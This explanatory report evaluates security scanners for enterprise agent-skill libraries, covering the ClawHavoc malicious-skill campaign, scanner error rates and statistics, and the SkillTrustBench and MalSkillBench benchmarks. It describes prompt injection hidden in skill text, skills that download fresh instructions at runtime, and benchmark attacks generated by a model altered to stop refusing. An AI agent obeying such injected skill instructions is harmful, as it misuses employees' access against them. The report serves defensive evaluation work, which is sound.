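# Evaluating security vetting tools for enterprise agent skill libraries: benchmarks, false admissions and blocked tool calls

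## Agent skills, vetting tools and the errors they can make

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts attached, that an AI agent loads for a particular job, such as filling in a PDF form or updating a customer record. An agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and call other software. Companies collect skills in libraries so that every employee's agent does a job the same way. A skill directs an agent that already has the employee's access rights, so a malicious skill can do a good deal of damage. Companies and public marketplaces therefore use vetting tools, also called scanners, to decide which skills to admit. Scanners make two kinds of error, admitting malicious skills and rejecting useful ones.

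### What a skill contains

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) found that researchers use the word "skill" for six different things, including stored program functions, trained add-ons to a model and records of past tasks. The scanners discussed here inspect one of the six, the package built around a file called SKILL.md. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced that format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025.

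Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill's SKILL.md file to open with a short header containing a name and a description (up to 1,024 characters) of what the skill does and when to use it. The body below the header is ordinary prose with no format restrictions. A skill may also include a folder of scripts, a folder of reference documents, and assets such as templates. Optional header fields include metadata (author, version), a note on requirements such as network access, and `allowed-tools`. The `allowed-tools` field is the nearest thing the format has to a permission list, but a scanner can't rely on it much because it is experimental, support for it varies between agents, and it approves tools in advance without forbidding any others.

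An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the whole body of that skill's SKILL.md file. It opens the other files only if the task calls for them. In Anthropic's example, Claude reads the main file of a PDF skill, then a second file about forms, and can run a ready-made Python script that extracts the form fields. Anthropic's developer documentation explains that the script's output enters the model's context (the text available to the model), but its code never does. This saves tokens, but it also means that the model will usually run a script it has not read, so any inspection of the code has to happen somewhere else.

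A skill combines scripts, which the computer executes literally, with prose, which the model interprets with some latitude. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, attribute much of the risk to the prose. A skill with no malicious file can still contain instructions for a capable agent to do something harmful, or a false description of its own scripts. They add that a skill with sweeping powers may be legitimate if its author documents them and the company deploys it in the right place. On this view, trust depends on how the skill's declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting fit together, and a scanner that examines only the files can assess only part of that.

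Real attacks often combine malicious code with prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack the model with hidden or deceptive instructions. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. All of them set off the team's malicious-code detector, and 91% also set off its prompt-injection detector. They also described a skill that downloads a fresh copy of its own instructions every time it runs, so the agent may later follow instructions that the reviewer never saw.

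### Public registries and the ClawHavoc campaign

Strangers can publish skills to a public registry. The best-known example is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Publishers needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills.

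The security company Koi disclosed the attack the next day. It had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign (Koi, *ClawHavoc*, 2026). The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and office integrations, and most directed users to install malware that steals passwords. By 9 February, ClawHub had begun scanning uploads (Underhill, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, 2026).

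Koi raised its count from 341 to 824 on 16 February, after the registry had grown past 10,700 skills. Antiy had counted 1,184 as of 5 February, so growth in the registry can't explain its higher total. The companies more likely counted different sets of skills. Koi's 341 covers skills on the marketplace at the time of its audit, whereas Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository and included packages that the registry had already taken down. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184. The companies may also have defined "malicious" differently. Koi's 341 is 12% of the skills it audited, but Antiy's total can't be given as a percentage of the 3,498 skills that remained on ClawHub after the clean-up, because most of the packages it counted were no longer there.

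### How a company library differs

A company knows who publishes the skills in its library and can make someone responsible for each one. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes the controls for Claude. An administrator can stop employees from uploading skills or require review before anything reaches the shared library. During review, a library owner sees every file, the scan result and any changes since the last version, then approves the skill for everyone or for particular groups. The approval covers one fixed version, so the author's later edits stay out of the library until an owner approves them.

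However, enterprise customers who have scanning switched on and have never chosen a publishing policy get the "Open" setting, which admits most employees' skills once they pass the automatic scan, without human approval. The scanner alone then decides whether those skills are admitted, so its errors become admission errors. Owners' submissions skip human review under every setting, even though Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, advises that authors should not review their own skills.

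Company skills also differ in needing internal data and working credentials, because they typically query sales data, update customer records or deploy software. Anthropic's guide lists warning signs for reviewers and rates several as high concern: any bundled script, any network call, and any reference to an outside tool server. These are worth checking, but an ordinary finance skill could have all three. A scanner that treats them as signs of malice may do well on a public registry and still reject a large share of a company's legitimate skills.

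### Kinds of vetting tool

Pattern rules, or static analysis, search a skill's text and code for known danger signs without running the code. SkillSpector, a scanner described in NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, works this way by default, and its catalogue has 68 vulnerability patterns in 17 categories. The method is fast and gives the same result every time it scans the same skill.

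Antivirus reputation checks compare a skill's files with known malware. VirusTotal combines roughly 70 antivirus engines with records of suspect web addresses. These checks are poor at detecting malicious prose, and OpenClaw acknowledged when it adopted VirusTotal that a skill that gives an agent harmful orders in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature".

In language-model review, a model reads the package and compares what the skill claims to do with what it appears to do. SkillSpector offers this as an option, and VirusTotal has a version called Code Insight. ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight classifies as benign, attaches a warning to those it classifies as suspicious, and blocks those it classifies as malicious.

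Sandbox execution means running a skill in an isolated environment to see what it does. *SkillScan*, a small command-line scanner, applies pattern rules and has a model predict the skill's behaviour, then runs the skill in a sandbox. In its checklist for administrators, Anthropic asks human reviewers to run a skill's scripts in a sandbox.

After a skill has been admitted, security tools can still check the agent's tool calls as it works. Microsoft Defender can scan a tool request for prompt injection before the tool runs. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says Defender blocks a suspicious call, notifies the user and raises an alert. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets operators write their own rules for what the agent may and may not do. Errors at this stage are measured by the block rate and the false-block rate, which count tool calls rather than skills.

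Vendors acknowledge that a clean scan proves little. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, a "pass" from Claude's scanner means that the scan did not find one kind of threat, a third-party skill built to misuse its access. The scanner also skips some skills, including those already in the organisation when an administrator switched it on and those that users create with Claude. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a similar check, which can mark an upload "Needs Review" or "Blocked", and states that the check should not replace customers' own review. An error rate measured on scanned uploads does not cover skills that bypass the scan.

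### The four outcomes of an admission decision

A skill is malicious or benign, and the scanner rejects or admits it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe a test on 1,000 skills whose true status the testers know.

| | Scanner rejects | Scanner admits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign skills | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

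The usual measures all come from these cells.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-admission rate | share of malicious skills let in | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | share of benign skills turned away | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Recall | share of malicious skills caught | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Precision | share of rejected skills that are malicious | 180 / 220 | 82% |
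| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 40 + 20) | 0.86 |

The false-admission rate of 10% is the share of submitted malicious skills that were admitted, not the share of the library that is malicious. The library now holds 780 skills, of which 20, or 2.6%, are malicious. That percentage depends on how many malicious skills people submitted, as do precision and F1. The two error rates and recall do not change merely because the mix of malicious and benign submissions changes.

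F1 is popular because it summarises a scanner's performance in one number, but it gives equal weight to missed malicious skills and wrongly rejected benign ones, since each adds one to the formula's denominator. Few companies would consider these errors equally bad, because a missed malicious skill may lead to the loss of their customer database, while a wrongly rejected benign one may take up an afternoon of a reviewer's time. F1 also leaves out the 760 benign skills that the scanner correctly admitted.

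Most scanners can be made stricter or looser, and each setting has its own pair of error rates, called an operating point. If a scanner can return warnings, its error rates also depend on whether testers count a skill with a warning as admitted or rejected, even though the scanner's verdicts stay the same. Anthropic's scanner, for example, lets people use such a skill once they acknowledge a banner. Suppose that 60 of the 180 malicious skills and 30 of the 40 benign skills "rejected" in the table had received only a warning. If the testers count those skills as admitted, the false-admission rate rises from 10% to 40% and the false-rejection rate falls from 5% to just over 1%.

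Testers must also decide how to count abstentions, the cases where a scanner returns no verdict. Anthropic blocks a skill until its scan has finished, so an abstention there acts as a rejection. Koc and colleagues grouped errors and missing results with clean verdicts when they compared ClawHub's scanners. If a scanner abstained on ten of the 200 malicious skills, counting those abstentions as admissions rather than rejections would raise its false-admission rate by five percentage points.

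### How much a test can establish

Every one of these rates is an estimate from a sample. A scanner that missed 20 of 200 malicious skills might miss somewhat more or fewer than 10% of all skills of that kind. A 95% interval puts a range on this. The procedure behind it is built so that, if testers drew many samples and computed a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For an observed proportion p in n trials, the simplest version is

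p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 200, the range is 5.8% to 14.2%. Here n is the number of malicious skills, not the total of 1,000 skills in the test. Adding thousands of benign skills would make the estimate of the false-rejection rate more precise, but not the estimate of the false-admission rate.

Small samples give very wide ranges. If the scanner had missed 2 of 20, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the simple formula would give an impossible range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better with small samples, gives about 3% to 30%. Two scanners whose scores differ by ten points on a test of that size may well be equally good.

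The simple formula fails when a scanner makes no errors in a test, because it returns a range of zero width, as if the test had proved the scanner perfect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with an error-free test. A scanner that catches all 30 malicious skills in a test might therefore still miss about one in ten, and it would need to catch about 300 without a miss to support a claim of "under 1%".

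Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, but malicious skills often aren't. Koi found that the 335 skills in the main ClawHavoc campaign used nearly identical tactics. A scanner with a single rule matching those tactics could catch all 335, and the 3/n rule would put its true false-admission rate below 0.9%, even though the test covered, in effect, only one attack.

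## The view that scanners should be scored on large labelled collections

A scanner that sorts skills into safe and unsafe is a classifier, and researchers normally test classifiers on examples with known labels. Supporters of this approach want a large, fixed, public collection of labelled skills, so that every scanner is tested on the same examples. Early comparisons used much smaller collections. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* covered eight scanners but had only three known malicious skills as its ground truth. A scanner that missed one of the three would have an observed false-admission rate of 33%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 79%.

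### The case for a shared test

Suppose one vendor reports 95% recall on its own samples and another reports 90% on different samples. A buyer can't tell which scanner is better, because the second vendor may have chosen harder samples. A shared labelled test removes that doubt, and it also helps when scanners disagree, as they often do. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?*, the launch post for the SkillTrustBench benchmark, cites Koc and colleagues' comparison of three scanners on ClawHub, in which 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. If one scanner calls a skill malicious and another calls it safe, only a trusted label can show which is wrong.

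A fixed collection also makes the test repeatable. Vendors keep changing their scanners' rules, prompts and underlying models, and a change that fixes one error may introduce others. After each update, a company can rerun the scanner on the same labelled skills and look at every verdict that changed, which software engineers call regression testing. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's developers do this with their own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. They collect its mistakes, revise its prompts and rules, and run regression tests on the new version.

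Public skills and labels also make a score easier to trust, because a customer or competitor can check the labels and repeat the run. A vendor that picks the samples, writes the labels and publishes the score can make almost any scanner look good, even without meaning to.

### How Tencent built SkillTrustBench

Zhuque Lab, a security lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Wu Baoyuan's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released SkillTrustBench in June 2026. They started with 62,652 skills from marketplaces and open-source communities, cleaned the data, drew a balanced sample and injected attacks into some of the skills to produce 5,520 test cases. The builders can be sure of the labels on injected attacks because they know what they put in, but these attacks may not look much like ones a criminal would write.

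Each case is normal, suspicious or malicious. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MaliciousSkillBench* that 2,863 cases are malicious and 1,643 are normal, which leaves 1,014 suspicious ones. AI-Infra-Guard sorts skills into the same three classes. Yang and colleagues call a skill normal if it raises no meaningful security concern, and malicious if it shows clear hostile intent or can directly cause harm. They call a skill suspicious if it does something risky or ambiguous but the evidence of intent is too weak to call it malicious.

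The benchmark also sorts threats into nine categories, numbered T01 to T09, by method of attack rather than by harm caused. T09, insecure coding, is unusual because it covers skills by honest developers who left a password in the code, asked for more permissions than they needed or failed to check their inputs. Tencent Zhuque Lab included these skills because an attacker could later exploit them.

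The normal cases matter as much as the attacks. If a collection held only obvious malware, a crude rule that flagged every dangerous command would score very well. SkillTrustBench therefore also tests whether a scanner avoids flagging legitimate skills that use powerful commands, such as a system administration skill that needs shell access.

SkillTrustBench's attacks are less varied than its nine categories might suggest. When Wang and colleagues mapped several collections onto a common list of attack types, they classified 2,755 of the benchmark's roughly 2,860 malicious skills as running or delivering harmful code. Many of these skills also involved other types of attack, but a scanner that was good at detecting harmful code and poor at everything else could still score well.

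### Strict and loose scoring

Recall and the false-rejection rate are defined for two classes, so a benchmark with three must merge the middle class with one of the others. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* uses what it calls loose scoring, which merges "suspicious" with "malicious" in both the labels and the scanner's verdicts. Strict scoring would count only "malicious" as a positive.

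Take a weather skill whose author carelessly left a password in the code, so that its correct label is "suspicious". If a scanner calls it malicious, loose scoring counts a success and strict scoring counts a false alarm. The two methods disagree in other cases as well:

| Correct label | Scanner's verdict | Loose scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Malicious | Correct | False alarm |
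| Suspicious | Normal | Miss | Correct |
| Malicious | Suspicious | Correct | Miss |
| Normal | Suspicious | False alarm | Correct |

The two scores can differ greatly. To save money, Tencent runs its leaderboard on a fixed subset of 556 cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. A scanner that called all 166 normal skills normal and the other 390 suspicious would earn a loose F1 of 1.0, but its strict recall would be zero because it never called anything malicious.

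Loose scoring suits a company that sends every flagged skill to a human reviewer, while strict scoring suits one that blocks skills with a "malicious" verdict and lets other flagged skills through with a warning, as a marketplace might.

Merging the classes also raises the score that a useless scanner can get. Positives make up 70% of the subset under loose scoring, so a scanner that flagged every skill would have 100% recall, 70% precision and a loose F1 of 0.82. A score of 0.85 on this leaderboard is therefore only about 0.03 better than flagging everything.

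### Scanners compared on one model

Tencent publishes two rankings, the first of which compares scanners. At launch, it covered NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Cisco's Skill Scanner and Skill Vetter. Tencent Zhuque Lab ran them all with the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, so that no scanner could score higher because it had a better model. Skill Vetter is itself a skill, a set of instructions for inspecting other skills before installation, and Tencent ran it in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

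When run in OpenClaw, Skill Vetter had the highest recall and F1. In Hermes Agent, it came second overall and raised the fewest false alarms. Cisco's scanner had good recall but flagged 24% of normal skills, while SkillSpector raised fewer false alarms but had the lowest recall. Tencent concluded that a scanner with too many false alarms may not make anyone safer, because users learn to ignore its warnings.

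Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, later ran the same three scanners on SkillTrustBench and got much higher false-alarm rates. Cisco's scanner with a language model flagged 53.7% of normal skills, more than twice the 24% Tencent reported for it. Skill Vetter flagged 42.9% in Hermes Agent and 49.5% in OpenClaw. Chance can't explain the gap for Cisco's scanner, since Tencent's figure comes from 166 normal skills and has a 95% interval of about 18% to 31%. More likely, the two teams used different models or scanner settings, or converted the scanner's output into the three classes differently. Tencent Zhuque Lab uses different conversion rules for different tools, and it warns against comparing scores on the subset with scores on the full collection.

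The scanners' rankings were more consistent across the two tests than their rates. Among these three scanners, the two versions of Skill Vetter had the best F1 scores in both tests, although they swapped places. A buyer could reasonably use the benchmark to draw up a shortlist, but should not expect a scanner to have the same false-alarm rate in the company's own library.

Scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable. Li and colleagues built a scanner, SkillSentry, and report that it flagged only 4.2% of normal skills and had an F1 of 0.96. The share of test cases that were positive can be calculated from precision, recall and the false-alarm rate. It is about 70% for the rival scanners, which matches the full collection under loose scoring, but about 51% for SkillSentry, so SkillSentry's score appears to come from a different selection of cases. A high F1 can also mean little here.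 In the same table, Cisco's default configuration, which uses no language model, scored 0.824, while flagging every skill in the full collection would have scored 0.825.

### One scanner run on nine models

In its second ranking, Tencent keeps the scanner fixed and changes the model inside it. The scanner is AI-Infra-Guard, which searches a skill's files for danger signs and then has a model read the files and judge whether the skill does what it claims. Yang and colleagues published results for nine models. They gave percentages, which convert exactly into counts on the 556-case subset:

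| Model | Loose F1 | Missed, of 390 suspicious or malicious | Wrongly flagged, of 166 normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.985 | 1 | 11 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.984 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.979 | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.978 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0.974 | 15 | 5 |
| Hy3 Preview | 0.971 | 17 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.962 | 20 | 9 |
| Mimo v2.5 | 0.960 | 20 | 11 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.957 | 4 | 31 |

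The scanner's false-alarm rate was 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18.7% with GPT-5.5, under the same instructions. Li and colleagues found that SkillSentry's F1 on SkillTrustBench also varied with the model, from 0.82 to 0.96. An error rate therefore applies to a scanner running a particular model, and a company should ask for new results whenever its vendor changes the model.

The counts in the table matter more than the ranking. First and second place differ by a single false alarm, and Tencent Zhuque Lab notes that GLM 5.1 cost less than a tenth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus caught 13 more risky skills than Gemini 3.5 Flash but also wrongly flagged nine more normal ones. A company worried mainly about data theft would probably choose Opus, while one with few reviewers might prefer Gemini.

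Loose scoring also hides how many non-malicious skills would be rejected in these results. Opus missed only one of the 390 suspicious or malicious skills, so it must have flagged at least 104 of the 105 suspicious ones. It also flagged 11 normal skills. A company that rejected everything flagged would therefore turn away at least 115 of the 271 skills that are not malicious, or 42%, compared with a published false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Rejecting a skill with a password in its code may well be the right decision, but it is not a correct detection of malware.

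In an August 2026 version of Tencent Zhuque Lab's leaderboard, DeepSeek v4 Flash had risen from fifth place to first, with exactly the figures that Yang and colleagues had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Tencent may have improved the scanner. The match could also be a labelling error or a coincidence, since any two models with one miss and 11 false alarms would have the same four published figures.

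### When the builder of the test also built the tool

Many tool authors test their scanners on small collections they made themselves. For example, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj wrote both the scanner SkillFortify and its benchmark, SkillFortifyBench, which has 540 samples, half of them malicious. The first release had an advertised precision of 100%, recall of 94.12% and F1 of 96.95% on that benchmark.

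Bhardwaj generated the samples with a program, using 13 types of attack taken from reported incidents. He generated the benign half to contain no malicious patterns, which makes it a poor test of false alarms on company skills that run scripts or contact outside servers. His score shows that the scanner mostly does what he designed it to do, but it gives little idea of how the scanner will handle skills written by other people. On a test drawn from three collections, one of them SkillFortifyBench itself, Wang and colleagues found that SkillFortify caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of benign ones.

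*AgentTrap* (2026) is another small test, with 91 malicious skills and 50 benign ones. The project's own language-model reviewer caught 80 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged two benign ones. A pattern-matching scanner caught 31 and wrongly flagged seven, and VirusTotal caught none. Some of the reviewer's lead may come from instructions that match the test's definition of an attack, since the same people wrote both. It may still be the best of the three.

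SkillTrustBench is ten times the size of SkillFortifyBench and uses real marketplace skills, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Tencent built the benchmark, and the model ranking uses Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. That scanner returns the benchmark's three classes directly, while other scanners' verdicts need translating. Its developers also know best where the benchmark draws the line between normal and suspicious. Tencent did not enter AI-Infra-Guard against the other scanners at launch, but readers can easily compare them because the model and scanner rankings use the same cases. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, Tencent's scanner wrongly flagged 3% of normal skills and Cisco's flagged 24%.

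This makes the model ranking better evidence about the nine models than about AI-Infra-Guard, though it doesn't imply that Tencent rigged the test. Repeat runs by outsiders would help, but Li and colleagues' study is not clearly one of these, because the names of two of its authors, Xiangfan Wu and Zonghao Ying, also appear on Tencent's technical report. The question matters somewhat in practice because ClawScan, a scanning project in the OpenClaw ecosystem, already recommends SkillTrustBench for evaluating scanners, according to Yang and colleagues.

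Independent ownership would remove the conflict of interest, but vendors could still tune their scanners to a public test. skillscan.sh's *Notices & attributions* describes a project that tries to address both problems. Despite its name, skillscan.sh is a scoreboard for scanners, and it keeps its test skills private so that vendors can't train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking its labels, and allowing such checks was one of the main reasons for wanting a public collection. A company can get some of the benefits of both approaches by using a public benchmark to choose candidates, then testing them on its own skills that no vendor has seen.

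## The view that only observed behaviour proves a skill malicious

Outsiders can check the labels in a public collection, but most labels are still based on someone's reading of a skill. Supporters of runtime testing argue that such a label is unproven until the skill has been run. A script that appears to steal passwords may crash before it sends anything, and an agent may ignore a malicious instruction buried in a long document. These supporters would run each skill in a sandbox and label it malicious only after seeing the harmful behaviour, which researchers call a runtime-verified label.

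Reading a skill's code and running it can give very different counts of malicious skills. protectskills' *MaliciousAgentSkillsBench* draws on 98,380 skills from two marketplaces. Static analysis flagged 4,287 of them, and behavioural tests confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of those flagged. If a benchmark labelled all 4,287 malicious, it would penalise scanners for admitting thousands of skills that no tester had seen do harm. Some of the other 4,130 may still be malicious, because a sandbox test shows only what a skill does under the conditions the testers set up.

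### How MalSkillBench makes and checks a malicious skill

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, applied the principle on a large scale. They began by listing the kinds of attack they wanted to cover. An attack can sit in a skill's code, in its text, or partly in each. The team listed 15 harmful behaviours, nine of which affect the computer, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files for ransom. Code, text or a mixture can deliver these nine. The other six affect the agent itself, for example by replacing its role or biasing its answers, and only text can deliver them. There are four ways of inserting an attack into code, three for text and three for mixed attacks, which gives

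9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108

combinations, or cells. The team generated attacks for every cell, so that the test would cover more than the attacks criminals happened to have published.

To make one sample, the system retrieves two real attacks from a store of 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 prompt-injection texts, and picks one of 3,458 ordinary skills as a disguise. A language model modified not to refuse harmful requests combines these into a malicious skill and lists the signs that would show the attack had worked, such as a connection to a particular server.

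A coding agent called OpenCode then loads the skill in a sandbox and receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, monitoring software records the network connections, file accesses and commands that follow. If the attack fails, the system feeds a description of the failure back to the generating model, which produces a new version, up to three times.

A sample passes if, for at least one expected behaviour e,

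m(e) is true, or conf(e) ≥ 0.7

Here m(e) means that one of the listed signs appeared in the record, and conf(e) is a second language model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the behaviour occurred. That model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges code and mixed attacks from a summary of the recorded activity, and text attacks from the agent's reply. One confirmed behaviour is enough, even if the skill was supposed to produce several.

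| Where the attack sits | Cells | Candidates | Passed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 36 | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Text | 45 | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Mixed | 27 | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| All | 108 | 3,757 | 3,214 | 85.5% |

The 543 failures support the case for running skills. Without the check, they would have entered the benchmark as attacks, and scanners would have lost marks for admitting them. Text attacks fail most often because they need the agent's cooperation. When the whole skill was built around the attack, 89.7% of text attacks passed the check, compared with 62.5% when the instruction was hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters.

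Guo and colleagues combined the 3,214 generated skills with 703 "wild" ones from public registries and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, for a total of 3,944 malicious skills. The benchmark also includes 4,000 benign skills from ClawHub. Two researchers checked the wild skills by reading them. The sandbox check covers only the generated skills, which make up 40% of the benchmark's 7,944.

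### How scanners performed

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on the full benchmark. The table shows six of them, including scanners from the software-monitoring company Sentry and the security company Snyk. Sentry's "full" mode adds a language model to its pattern rules.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed, of 3,944 | False-admission rate | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | False-rejection rate |
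|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 64 | 1.6% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | 287 | 7.3% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 527 | 13.4% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 2,541 | 64.4% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 2,814 | 71.3% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 3,093 | 78.4% | 4 | 0.1% |

Sentry's full mode had the highest F1, 0.886, but a company that rejected everything it flagged would turn away almost a quarter of the benign skills in the test. Its precision was 80.5% on a test in which half the skills were malicious, and would be far lower where attacks are rare. AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills and flagged benign ones at similar rates. Cisco's scanner with a language model made both errors more often than Sentry's full mode.

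Sentry's full mode, the strongest scanner, had a recall of 97.6% on text attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on prompt injection. The scanners just behind it missed far more text attacks than code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard missed 25.2% of text attacks and less than 1% of code attacks, while Cisco's scanner with a language model missed 16.9% and 3.5%. Both did especially badly on skills that slipped biased or false content into an agent's answers, with AI-Infra-Guard catching 35.8% of these and Cisco's scanner 32.1%. Ordinary skills also tell the agent what to write, so a scanner has to judge whether the instruction serves the advertised task.

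Guo and colleagues tried 11 older security tools designed for software packages or for prompt injection. The tools with high recall also flagged most benign skills. One of them, Attention Tracker, had 100% recall because it flagged every skill in the benchmark.

Even with runtime-verified labels, a scanner's error rates in one test may not hold in another. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, retested several of the scanners on samples that included 150 of the same 4,000 benign skills. The paper's recall and F1 figures imply that Cisco's scanner flagged 12% to 17% of those 150, depending on the language model, compared with 36.6% in the original test. As with this scanner's conflicting results on SkillTrustBench, differences in model, version or settings probably explain the gap.

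### Why wild samples alone change the ranking

On the 703 wild skills, VirusTotal's false-admission rate drops from 78.4% to 12.1% and Snyk's from 71.3% to 22.8%, while AI-Infra-Guard's rises from 13.4% to 26.0%. A buyer who saw only these results would prefer VirusTotal to AI-Infra-Guard, the opposite of what the full benchmark suggests.

The main reason is that the wild skills are so alike. Of the 703 skills, 609 (86.6%) deliver malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two accounts supplied 569 of the 703 (81%). VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only about 14% of the other 94. The average mostly reflects the malware-delivery skills because they make up most of the set.

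VirusTotal's results probably also depend on whether antivirus companies have seen the files before. Across the whole benchmark, it caught 73.3% of malware-delivery skills, but nearly all of those were wild skills, so it must have caught very few of the 220 generated ones. Guo and colleagues found the wild skills by following up public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies had probably already seen many of the files. The generated skills were new, and some may point to malware that doesn't exist, which would leave an antivirus engine with nothing to detect.

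The two rankings are only partly reversed, although Guo and colleagues describe them as almost opposite. Cisco's scanner with a language model does well in both, catching 98.2% of the wild skills. Sentry's full mode missed 64 skills in the entire benchmark. Even if all 64 were wild, it would have caught 91% of the wild set, more than VirusTotal's 87.9%.

The wild set also contains many duplicates. When Yang, Ying and colleagues removed exact copies, only 193 of the 703 skills remained, and they upheld 148 of those as malicious after reviewing them by hand. A confidence interval that treats the 703 skills as independent would therefore be much too narrow.

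Neither set shows how often a company will face each kind of attack. The wild skills come from a few campaigns in early 2026, and the mix of generated skills reflects the researchers' decision to fill every cell. Recall for each behaviour is more useful than either average because a company can give more weight to the attacks it fears most.

### What a runtime-verified label can miss

Solid evidence usually supports the label for code and mixed attacks. The median code sample produced seven of the recorded signs, and the median mixed sample produced six. For the 1,300 text attacks, 40% of the generated skills, the label rests mainly on the judge's reading of the agent's reply. The judge's median confidence was 0.97, but high confidence doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

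GPT-5.4-mini, the benchmark's judge, was also the model inside AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner when Guo and colleagues tested them. If it fails to recognise some kinds of attack, the benchmark could leave out some of the attacks that those two scanners would miss. The overlap is only partial, because the judge was given the agent's reply and a list of expected effects, whereas the scanners were given only the skill. Any advantage to the two scanners was evidently small, since both did worse on text attacks than Sentry's scanner, which used Claude Haiku 4.5.

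An injection that the agent noticed and refused also counts as a positive. The yield of 75.8% is therefore the share of text attacks that the agent either obeyed or recognised, not the attackers' success rate. A refusal is weak evidence of behaviour, because it shows only that one model judged the text malicious, much as a scanner would. The rule discards attacks that the agent neither obeyed nor noticed, which may remove some of the subtlest ones and make the test easier for scanners that use language models.

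Other researchers treat refusals differently. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the evidence confirms that the intended harm occurred, so an attack that the agent refused would not count. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) still labels a skill malicious if the agent refuses its harmful instructions, but records the outcome as "harmful blocked" rather than "harmful executed".

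This last approach is the most useful for testing scanners. A company would want its scanner to catch an attack that one agent refused, since another agent might obey it. Recording the outcome separately also lets readers see how many labels depend on refusals.

Failing to observe harm is very weak evidence that a skill is safe. In the experiments for *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers observed the malicious code executing in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to their set-up, in which a run ended after 120 seconds, often after the agent had announced that it would run the code but before the command had finished. Labelling skills by observed execution alone would have marked almost all of these deliberately malicious skills as safe.

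The benign half of MalSkillBench was not verified at runtime. It consists of the 4,000 most downloaded ClawHub skills that had passed the registry's security screening. VirusTotal takes part in that screening, so skills it considers malicious were unlikely to be in the set. VirusTotal's four false alarms are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a company's own skills. The generated attacks were disguised using skills from a different marketplace, SkillsMP, so a scanner might also pick up on differences between the two sources. Running the scanners on the 3,458 original SkillsMP skills would help check this, because many of them differ from an attack in the benchmark only by the malicious addition.

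Guo and colleagues had two researchers check the generated labels on 300 samples, 100 for each attack type, and both agreed with every label. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the labels could still be wrong, or 3% for text attacks alone. The researchers could also see the system's evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree. Yang, Ying and colleagues later examined a sample of 150 skills that were labelled malicious but that scanners had missed, and found two from MalSkillBench with no malicious content in their files. They did not look for similar mistakes among the skills that every scanner had caught.

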